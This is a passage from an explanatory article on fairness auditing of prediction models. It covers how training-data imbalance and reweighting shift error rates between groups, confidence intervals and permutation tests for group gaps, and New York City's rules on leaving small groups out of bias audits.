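|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 : 1 | .80 | .65 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 : 1 | .725 | .725 |

The .15 gap in the first row is real, and base rates can't explain it because they are equal. Balancing the training data closes the gap but makes the model perform worse for the larger group. If the model could learn a separate rule for each group, both AUCs would be .80 whatever the groups' shares of the training data.

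Even a model flexible enough to fit both groups may learn the majority's pattern first. Neural networks learn in small steps, and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, shows that each group's contribution to a step is proportional to its share of the data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the majority of a set of images, then continued with all the data, including a minority of about 3%. The network needed another 469 passes through the data, on average, to reach the nearest solution that took both groups into account, although its parameters changed by only about 0.6%. A developer who stopped after a few hundred passes could have a model that still largely ignored the minority.

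A small group also provides less information, especially when the outcome is rare. If a training set of 5,000 people is 10% women and 5% of women are positive, it contains about 25 positive women. An estimate of the women's base rate would typically be off by about 20% of its value. With equal numbers of women and men, there would be 125 positive women and the typical error would be about 9%. Learning how each symptom predicts illness in women takes many more cases than learning the base rate. These errors become part of the model, so testing it on a million people would measure their effects more precisely but wouldn't reduce them.

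### Does a larger share of the training data help?

To measure how imbalance changes a model, researchers have to vary the training data while keeping the test set the same. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment for several pairs of groups. Each model was first trained on an ordinary mix of cases, then trained further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The table shows the average improvement in a group's performance as its share of this second dataset rose from 0% to 100%, estimated by fitting a straight line to the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

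| Task | Groups | Change in balanced accuracy | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant skin lesions | Women and men | +.058 | +.032 |
| | Random split | −.010 | −.002 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | Women and men | +.004 | +.002 |
| | White and non-white patients | −.003 | +.001 |
| Toxic online comments | Comments that do and don't mention sexual orientation | +.094 | +.089 |
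| | Random split | +.008 | +.007 |

For skin lesions, moving from all-male to all-female training data would change the gap in balanced accuracy between the sexes by about 12 percentage points, because one sex gains while the other loses. For chest X-rays, the same move would change the gap by less than 1 point. The random splits, where each group's share of the training data shouldn't matter, show roughly how much of these changes is noise.

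Alloula and colleagues found that the effect was larger when the model's internal representations of the two groups were further apart within each class, positive or negative. If fluid around the lungs looks much the same in women and men, the model can learn nearly as much about women from X-rays of men as from X-rays of women. A group's initial share of the training data did not consistently predict how much it would benefit from a larger one.

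A simulation by Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, is consistent with this. They varied the groups' shares of 5,000 training cases and always tested on 6,000 cases split evenly between the groups, repeating each setting 1,000 times. When the features predicted the outcome in the same way for both groups, giving the smaller group more weight or adding copies of its members only added noise. When the features predicted the outcome differently in each group, both methods raised the smaller group's AUC, but they improved its true positive rate less consistently.

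If a performance gap between groups remains after balanced training, the groups' shares of the training data can't fully explain it. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on seven mixes of female and male patients and tested them on balanced data (*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, 2026). AUC was clearly higher for men when the training data were all or 95% male, but there was no clear gap when the data were balanced or mostly female. But the classifiers did best for the youngest patients whether the training data were mostly young, mostly old or balanced, perhaps because wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin.

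Balancing one stage of training may also leave a gap at the decision threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. None had a significant AUC gap between racial groups. But in one hospital, 107 had a significant gap in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. The pattern was the same when the researchers pretrained the image-processing part of the model on race-balanced data.

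Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, but kept the group in the test data. They concluded that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation, and that biased labels can do more harm, particularly when other features reveal people's group membership.

### Reweighting the training data

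Developers often try to correct imbalance by giving some training cases more weight than others. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to test a widely used version of this method developed by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Each dataset had 10,000 people, with 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's base rate was always 10%. The researchers generated 3,000 datasets for each of the six combinations and trained six classifiers on each dataset, with and without reweighting. The models could use group membership and three other features, which had the same distribution in both groups. A predicted risk above 50% counted as a positive label.

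One classifier was a logistic regression with the same form as the process that generated the outcomes, so no model could have suited the data better. Without reweighting, its false negative rate was 15.8 percentage points higher for group A than for group B when A's base rate was 7%, and 10.3 points lower when A's base rate was 13.5%. The gap was essentially zero when the two groups had equal base rates.

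These gaps are an example of infra-marginality, because a smaller share of the positives in a low-risk group have a risk above 50%. Unequal group sizes in the training data did not cause the gaps. With a base rate of 13.5%, for example, the model labelled 12.6% of group A positive whether A made up a fifth or half of the data. The features had the same effects in both groups, so the model could learn those effects from all the data.

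Reweighting gives each person a weight that depends on their group and outcome:

weight = (group's share of the data × outcome's share of the data) / share of the data with both

If *p* is the overall base rate and *p*g is the group's, this simplifies to *p*/*p*g for positives and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*g) for negatives. When group A is a 20% minority with a base rate of 13.5%, the overall base rate is 10.7% and the weights are:

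| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (base rate 13.5%) | .79 | 1.03 |
| Group B (base rate 10%) | 1.07 | .99 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 10.7%. But each group's total weight hasn't changed, so the minority still accounts for only 20% of the average loss. This kind of reweighting therefore doesn't correct underrepresentation, unlike the group weights that Kumar and Rose tested.

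The effect on predictions is easiest to see in odds. Weighting multiplies the odds that a person is positive by the positive weight divided by the negative weight. This ratio is the same for everyone in a group, so in log-odds it adds a constant:

shift in log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*g/(1 − *p*g))

The shift is −.26 for group A and +.08 for group B. A member of A whose true risk is 50% now gets a predicted risk of 43%. Keeping the cutoff at 50% after this shift has the same effect as leaving the predictions alone and using a cutoff of 57% for group A and 48% for group B. (The formula holds exactly only in large samples, for an unpenalised logistic regression of the correct form that uses group membership.)

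A uniform shift moves each group to a different point on its ROC curve but leaves the curve and its AUC unchanged, so reweighting doesn't help this model tell positives from negatives in either group.

### Why the smaller group moves most

The overall base rate is an average in which the larger group counts for more, so it lies closer to the larger group's base rate. For two groups, the distance is:

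distance from a group's base rate to the overall rate = other group's share × difference in base rates

When A is a 20% minority, its distance is .80 × 3.5, or 2.8 percentage points. Group B's is .20 × 3.5, or 0.7 points. Ionescu and colleagues found that the harm to the group with the higher base rate was greatest when that group was small:

| Higher-risk group's share of the data | Base rates (higher-risk group, other group) | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
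|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | −.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | −.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | −.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The second and third rows have similar shifts but different rises in the false negative rate. In the third row, the higher-risk group had more positives close to the cutoff, so a similar shift turned more of them into false negatives.

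When the higher-risk group was the minority, reweighting reduced the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The minority's rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for 74% of the improvement in parity, while the majority's rate fell only from about 41% to 39%. An auditor who saw only the gap before and after reweighting would probably call this a success.

In a population of 10,000 people with these groups, the model would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. The changes in false positives also nearly cancel. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and combination, so someone checking only overall accuracy would not have noticed that errors had moved from one group to the other.

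The other classifiers showed much the same pattern. The false negative rate of a higher-risk minority rose by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (regularised logistic regression). The decision tree had the strangest result, because the minority's and majority's false negative rates differed by only 0.3 points at first, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The minority's rate rose by 4.5 points, while the majority's hardly changed.

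A better parity score after reweighting therefore doesn't necessarily mean better predictions for anyone. In the logistic regression, reweighting lowered the majority's effective cutoff, which produced more true positives but also more false positives. The original risk estimates were as good as the data allowed, and reweighting made them less accurate for both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for parity achieved by making results worse for some people, and demonstrates it with standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. The reweighting simulation is a partial case because one group's false negative rate rose while the other's fell.

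Ionescu and colleagues note that the effects could differ when a model doesn't use group membership directly but other features partly reveal it, as is common in medicine. They tested only one cutoff and one way of reweighting, and their simulated features were unrelated to each other and to group membership.

### When cases go unrecorded

The simulation used accurate labels, and its authors say that reweighting may correct a harm when a group's cases are under-recorded. Their example is postpartum depression. If it is more common in a minority and doctors record every case, reweighting will lower the minority's predicted risk and make the model miss more cases. But if women in the minority are less likely to be screened or treated, their recorded base rate may be lower than the majority's. Reweighting will then raise their predicted risk, which may bring it closer to the truth.

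In the simulation, when the base rate was 7% in the minority and 10% in the majority, reweighting lowered the minority's false negative rate by 11.2 percentage points and raised the majority's by 2.0. That change could be desirable if the minority's true rate were also 10% and doctors had missed some of its cases. The recorded base rates would be the same either way, so a developer would need other evidence, such as screening rates, to know whether reweighting corrected or distorted the predictions.

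## How can an auditor tell a real gap from one made by imbalance?

An auditor can check whether the gap remains when both groups have the same base rate, and whether it is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The second check is often inconclusive because there are too few people, and the auditor should then report a wide interval instead of a verdict. A gap that passes both checks may still come from differences in how risk is distributed within each group, which the auditor can examine with weighted evaluation.

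### Counting positives and negatives

The number of positives and negatives in each group shows which statistics the data can support. Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts a disease on 400 patients:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 10 | 90 |
| Positives that the model finds | 6 | 72 |
| Negatives | 90 | 210 |
| Negatives that it wrongly flags | 9 | 21 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | .60 | .80 |
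| False positive rate (FPR) | .10 | .10 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | .40 | .77 |

The TPR gap is −.20, but it would have been −.10 if the model had correctly identified one more woman with the disease. The PPV gap is larger, at −.37, but 30% of the men have the disease and only 10% of the women do, so that gap first needs to be checked for the effect of this difference in prevalence.

### Recalculating at a common base rate

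The formulas for PPV and negative predictive value (NPV), with *p* as the base rate, are:

PPV = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

NPV = (1 − FPR) × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − FPR) × (1 − *p*) + (1 − TPR) × *p*)

*Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* uses these formulas to work out what a medical test result means for patients in different risk groups, inserting each group's own prevalence. A fairness auditor does the opposite and inserts the same *p* for both groups:

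| Base rate | PPV (women, men) | Gap | NPV (women, men) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | .40, .77 | −.37 | .95, .91 | +.04 |
| 10% for both | .40, .47 | −.07 | .95, .98 | −.02 |
| 30% for both | .72, .77 | −.05 | .84, .91 | −.07 |

At least 30 of the 37 points in the PPV gap therefore come from the difference in base rates. The NPV gap changes direction, so the model's negative predictions looked more reliable for women only because fewer women have the disease.

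Medical researchers follow the same rule when they compare tests. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* warns that predictive values are comparable only between populations with the same prevalence.

The choice of common base rate changes the size of a PPV gap but not its direction, because the group with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher PPV at every base rate. It makes sense to choose a rate that occurs where the model is used. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that a model with equal PPVs at training time can lose that equality if base rates later change by different amounts in different groups, so an auditor might also try the rates expected in future.

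Recalculating PPV at a common base rate can reveal a gap as well as remove one. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50%, a TPR of .60 and an FPR of .20, while another has a base rate of 20%, a TPR of .90 and an FPR of .075. Both groups have a PPV of .75. At a common base rate of 35%, the first group's PPV is .62 and the second's is .87.

The method assumes that a group's TPR and FPR would stay the same if its base rate changed, which is true under label shift but not in general. It also doesn't account for sampling error. In the hospital example, the ratio of TPR to FPR is 6 for women and 8 for men. The women's ratio divided by the men's is .75, with an approximate 95% interval from .30 to 1.85, so we can't tell from the data which group would have the higher PPV at a common base rate.

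### Putting an interval on every gap

The simplest interval for a gap between two rates, the Wald interval, is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly in small groups because an observed rate of 0 or 1 gets a standard error of zero. If the model had found all ten women, the gap of +.20 would have an interval from +.12 to +.28, which is far too narrow for ten people.

Newcombe's method avoids this problem. It starts with a Wilson interval for each group, which contains every true rate *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. The ends of the interval are the two solutions of:

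(observed rate − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

Here *m* is the number of positives. For 6 out of 10, the interval runs from .31 to .83, and for 72 out of 90 it runs from .71 to .87. Newcombe's method then squares the distances from the observed rates to these limits, adds them and takes the square root:

lower limit = −.20 − √((.60 − .31)² + (.87 − .80)²) = −.50

upper limit = −.20 + √((.83 − .60)² + (.80 − .71)²) = +.05

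*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* uses the same "square-and-add" approach for another difference between two independent proportions. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on samples of 5 to 50, and found that this one had better coverage (how often an interval contains the true value) than any of the simple methods.

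The hospital's data are therefore compatible with a model that finds far fewer, or slightly more, of the women who have the disease. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, the interval would run from −.30 to −.11, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. If the model had found all ten women, Newcombe's interval would run from −.09 to +.29.

### Bootstrap intervals for the AUC

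Newcombe's method doesn't work for the AUC, because the AUC is a share of pairs rather than of people. The usual alternative is to bootstrap within each group. For the hospital, the auditor would resample the 100 women and the 300 men separately, thousands of times, compute the AUC gap each time, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval.

Resampling within groups keeps the group sizes fixed, but the number of positives still varies. If a group of 100 had only three positives, about 5% of the resamples would contain no positives, leaving their AUC undefined. Resampling positives and negatives separately within each group prevents this.

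Choi and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of interval on a model that predicts which students will graduate and which will drop out. Their dataset had 3,630 students, of whom 70% of the women and 44% of the men graduated. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the students and tested it on the rest:

| | Women | Men | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | .679 | .616 | .063 | −.028 to .153 (Newcombe) |
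| AUC | .722 | .69 | .032 | −.004 to .069 (bootstrap) |

A false positive here is a student who drops out after the model predicts graduation. Both intervals include zero, so Choi and colleagues could not rule out that the model performs equally well for women and men. But the first interval also includes a gap of 15 percentage points, which could matter to a university that uses the model to decide whom to help.

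The AUC interval is probably too narrow. Each bootstrap sample had 3,630 students, the size of the full dataset, although the test set had only about 1,089. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC gives an interval of about −.03 to .10 for 1,089 students. With 3,630 students, it gives almost exactly the published interval.

Neither interval would have shown what caused a gap. Because women graduated more often, they could have a higher false positive rate even if every predicted risk were correct.

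### A randomization test for ABROCA

The bootstrap doesn't work well for ABROCA, whose intervals can exclude zero even when the true curves are identical. Borchers first checked whether ABROCA follows a standard distribution that could supply a test. None fitted, and even the closest, the Weibull distribution, was wrong in the tails. He therefore proposed a randomization test:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
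2. Shuffle the group labels at random and calculate ABROCA again, many times.
3. Take the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This is the *p*-value.

The shuffled values are also biased upward, so comparing the real value with them accounts for the bias. The double-corrected estimator and the centred test make similar adjustments for the variance across groups and Rank Graduation Fairness, respectively.

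Borchers then measured the test's power, which is how often it detects a real difference. With 1,000 people in a balanced test set, power reached the usual target of 80% only when the groups' true AUCs differed by .10 or more. For a difference of .05, even 2,000 people weren't enough. When 90% of people belonged to one group or had one outcome, power remained low even with 2,000 people and a difference of .10.

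A test of the signed AUC difference should have somewhat more power when the ROC curves don't cross. For 2,000 people with normally distributed scores and group AUCs of .80 and .70, its power would be roughly 75% to 80% if only the groups or only the outcomes were split 90/10. If both were split 90/10 and the smaller group had the lower AUC, its power would be about 35%.

### Which labels to shuffle

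Shuffling group labels across everyone works only if the groups have the same base rate. In the hospital data, 100 of the 400 patients have the disease. After a shuffle, the 100 people labelled "women" include about 25 positives, but the real group had only 10. The shuffled TPRs are therefore more precise than the real ones, so the shuffled gaps tend to be smaller than those chance would produce in the real groups.

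If the auditor instead shuffles labels among the positives and separately among the negatives, every shuffled group of women has 10 positives and 90 negatives. The results are quite different:

| | Positives labelled "women" | Typical chance gap in TPR | *p*-value for the gap of −.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling across everyone | About 25 | 10 points | About .04 |
| Shuffling within each outcome | 10 | 14 points | .22 |

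An auditor who used the first method would wrongly conclude that the gap was statistically significant.

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation with two groups of 200 people each. The base rates were 80% and 20%, and the model had a TPR of .90 in both groups, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. Shuffling group labels across everyone raised a false alarm 12.2% of the time, which is close to what the standard errors predict. The standard error of the TPR gap is .053 for the real groups, which have about 160 and 40 positives, but .042 for the shuffled groups, which have about 100 each.

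ABROCA has the same problem. Suppose two groups of 500 have base rates of 50% and 5% and the same true ROC curve, with an AUC of .80. Chance alone would produce an average ABROCA of about .055, but shuffling group labels across everyone would give an average of only about .035. Borchers's test shuffles labels this way. That was valid in his simulations, where both groups had the same base rate, but it could raise many false alarms on real data where base rates differ. Shuffling labels within each outcome would avoid this.

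Shuffling within each outcome still assumes that positives have the same distribution of features in both groups, and that negatives do too. Groups can have equal AUCs without meeting this condition. A small *p*-value then means that the groups differ in some way, but not necessarily in the statistic the auditor chose.

DiCiccio and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each gap by its standard error, both for the real groups and for every shuffle. This is called studentizing, and it corrects for the change in precision. It reduced the false-alarm rate in their simulation to 4.9%, even though they still shuffled across everyone. A basic bootstrap within groups had a false-alarm rate of 10.8%, perhaps because the second group had only about four missed positives to resample.

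Studentizing relies on the statistic being approximately normal in large samples. Gaps in TPR and AUC meet that condition, but ABROCA doesn't when the groups' true ROC curves are the same, so shuffling within outcomes is safer for ABROCA.

### Reporting the power of the test

A non-significant result means little unless the auditor also reports the test's power. Suppose the hospital had decided in advance that a 20-point gap in TPR would be unacceptable, and the true rates were .60 for women and .80 for men. With 10 positive women and 90 positive men in the test set, the hospital would miss this gap about two thirds of the time, because Newcombe's interval would include zero. To reach 80% power, it would need about 50 positive women and 450 positive men, which would take a test set of about 2,000 patients.

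The auditor should calculate power for a gap large enough to matter rather than for the observed gap. Power calculated from the observed gap is just the *p*-value in another form, so it adds no information.

False alarms become more likely when an auditor tests many groups. With forty independent tests at the 5% level, a model that treated every group alike would have an 87% chance of failing at least one. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the "false flagging rate", the expected share of flagged groups that shouldn't have been flagged. The standard procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With forty groups and a limit of 5%, the auditor finds the last *p*-value no larger than its rank times .05/40, then flags that group and every group ranked before it.

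Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for all groups at once. Their first limits were too loose to be useful for small groups, so they rescaled the calculation by group size. The rescaled limits are usable, but only for groups above a minimum size.

### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues propose choosing the method according to the counts. For selection rates, the auditor divides people into four cells: those labelled positive and those labelled negative, in the group and in everyone else. If every cell has at least 30 people, the auditor uses a Wald test. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian model called the Dirichlet-multinomial:

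1. Add one imaginary person to each cell. This represents a "flat" prior, which treats every combination of the four shares as equally likely before the auditor sees the data.
2. Draw many sets of plausible shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
3. Calculate the gap for each draw and take the middle 95% of the gaps.
4. Report a violation if this interval excludes zero.

For the hospital's TPR gap, the four cells are the 6 positives the model found and the 4 it missed among women, and the 72 it found and the 18 it missed among men. With these counts, the auditor would use the Bayesian model, which gives an interval of about −.50 to +.06, almost the same as Newcombe's.

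The researchers tested their method on 20 random train-test splits each of COMPAS and Adult, comparing it with the common rule that any selection-rate gap above .10 is a violation. For one small group in COMPAS, the .10 rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the new method never did. For a large group in Adult, the gap was below .10 but statistically significant under the new method.

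The choice between Wald and Bayesian intervals matters most for tiny groups, as these selection-rate gaps in Adult show:

| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval (flat prior) | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −.204 to −.192 | −.190 to .488 | −.204 to −.192 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −.271 to .041 | −.176 to .176 | −.203 to .073 |
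| White women over 65 | 210 | −.182 to −.123 | −.174 to −.115 | −.178 to −.118 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −.130 to −.097 | −.127 to −.097 | −.130 to −.098 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is only about one percentage point wide, and bootstrapping doesn't help. The model predicted a high income for neither girl, so every bootstrap sample of them has a selection rate of zero. Choi and colleagues advise bootstrapping when a researcher can't collect more data, but resampling can't supply information that the original sample lacks.

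The Bayesian interval is more cautious, but with so few people it depends on the prior. With priors based on the training data, its upper limit fell from .488 to between .000 and .037. The choice of prior made little difference for the two larger groups.

Ferrara and colleagues also checked their cutoff of 30 people per cell. Across all splits and groups in Adult, the method found 1,159 violations when they used the Wald test for any group with at least one person in every cell. The total fell to 1,098 with a cutoff of 10 and stayed almost constant at higher cutoffs, so a cutoff of 30 is cautious for these data.

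These results show that the new method gives more consistent answers than a fixed threshold, but they can't show how often those answers are right, because nobody knows the true gaps in COMPAS or Adult. The method also accounts only for chance, so a base-rate difference can still produce a statistically significant selection-rate gap.

### Are intervals better than tests?

Choi and colleagues recommend intervals over *p*-values. They argue that researchers often misread a non-significant *p*-value as evidence that a model is fair, especially when the group is too small for a test to detect bias. An interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. They also think researchers should ask how biased a model is rather than whether it is biased, because no useful educational model is entirely free of bias.

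An audit often has to end in a decision, and an auditor who uses a test has to choose who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe an "optimist", who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes the opposite. The paper's standard of fairness is good enough performance for every group, rather than equal performance across groups.

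Suppose the hospital requires a TPR of at least .70 for everyone. The women's observed rate is .60. Adding 1.64 standard errors gives .85, and subtracting them gives .35. The optimist passes the model because .85 is above .70, while the pessimist fails it because .35 is below .70. Both pass it for men. If there were 65 or more positive women and their observed rate were still .60, the optimist would fail the model too.

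Under the optimist's rule, a developer with little data about a group is more likely to pass, whereas the pessimist's rule rewards collecting more data. The pessimist's rule seems the better choice when a missed disease could kill someone, although it will also reject many good models when a group is small.

Intervals and tests are more alike than this debate suggests, since both limits in the hospital example are the ends of a 90% interval. An auditor can also use an interval to make a decision if they choose the smallest gap that matters before looking at the data. If that gap is .10, the selection-rate gap for white women over 65 in Adult is large enough to matter, because its whole interval is below −.10. The gap for Black people is clearly not zero, but its interval extends to both sides of −.10. The hospital's interval of −.50 to +.05 includes both zero and gaps far larger than .10,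 so the hospital can't tell whether its gap matters.

### Leaving small groups out

Some auditors exclude groups below a minimum size. Choi and colleagues note that some studies use a minimum of ten people, but in their own simulations, groups of that size easily produced false gaps of 10 points or more.

New York City requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to get an annual bias audit, which compares each category's selection rate with the highest rate. Under the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor may leave a category out of this comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the category's size and selection rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms the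 2% limit and says the department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

The rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41%) and 52% of white men, who had the highest rate. The ratio of these rates is .79, the only one in the table below the .80 that the four-fifths rule requires. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to .90. Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from −.31 to +.12, so an auditor has good reason not to treat the ratio as evidence of discrimination. But the interval is also compatible with a serious disadvantage, and an auditor who used the exclusion would remove the only ratio that might prompt someone to investigate.

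A percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is large enough, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. The city's second example has 168 applicants, so a group of four makes up 2.4% of the data and the auditor must include it, even though one person changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. But in an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 19,000.

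Himmelreich and colleagues object to rules that apply a lower standard to small groups, which are often the groups that fairness audits are meant to protect. They criticise a method by Kearns and co-authors that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. If the limit is .01, the weighted gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member.

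Such a method also discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is .007 and the model passes. If collecting more data raises the group's share to 20%, the gap becomes .14 and the model fails. (The paper gives .014, apparently by mistake.) New York's exclusion creates a similar incentive, although publishing the excluded group's selection rate weakens it.

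Percentage limits also work badly for combinations of characteristics. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a European audit covering ethnicity, nationality, gender and three other characteristics could have 2,592 groups. At most 50 of those can each make up at least 2% of the data, so a rule like New York's would let the auditor leave out nearly all of them.

An auditor can publish the counts and an interval for every group, and state which intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. Combining data can narrow some of these intervals. New York, for example, allows an audit to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which gives small groups more people without lowering the standard for them. The pooled gap is an average, though, so it could hide a problem at one employer.
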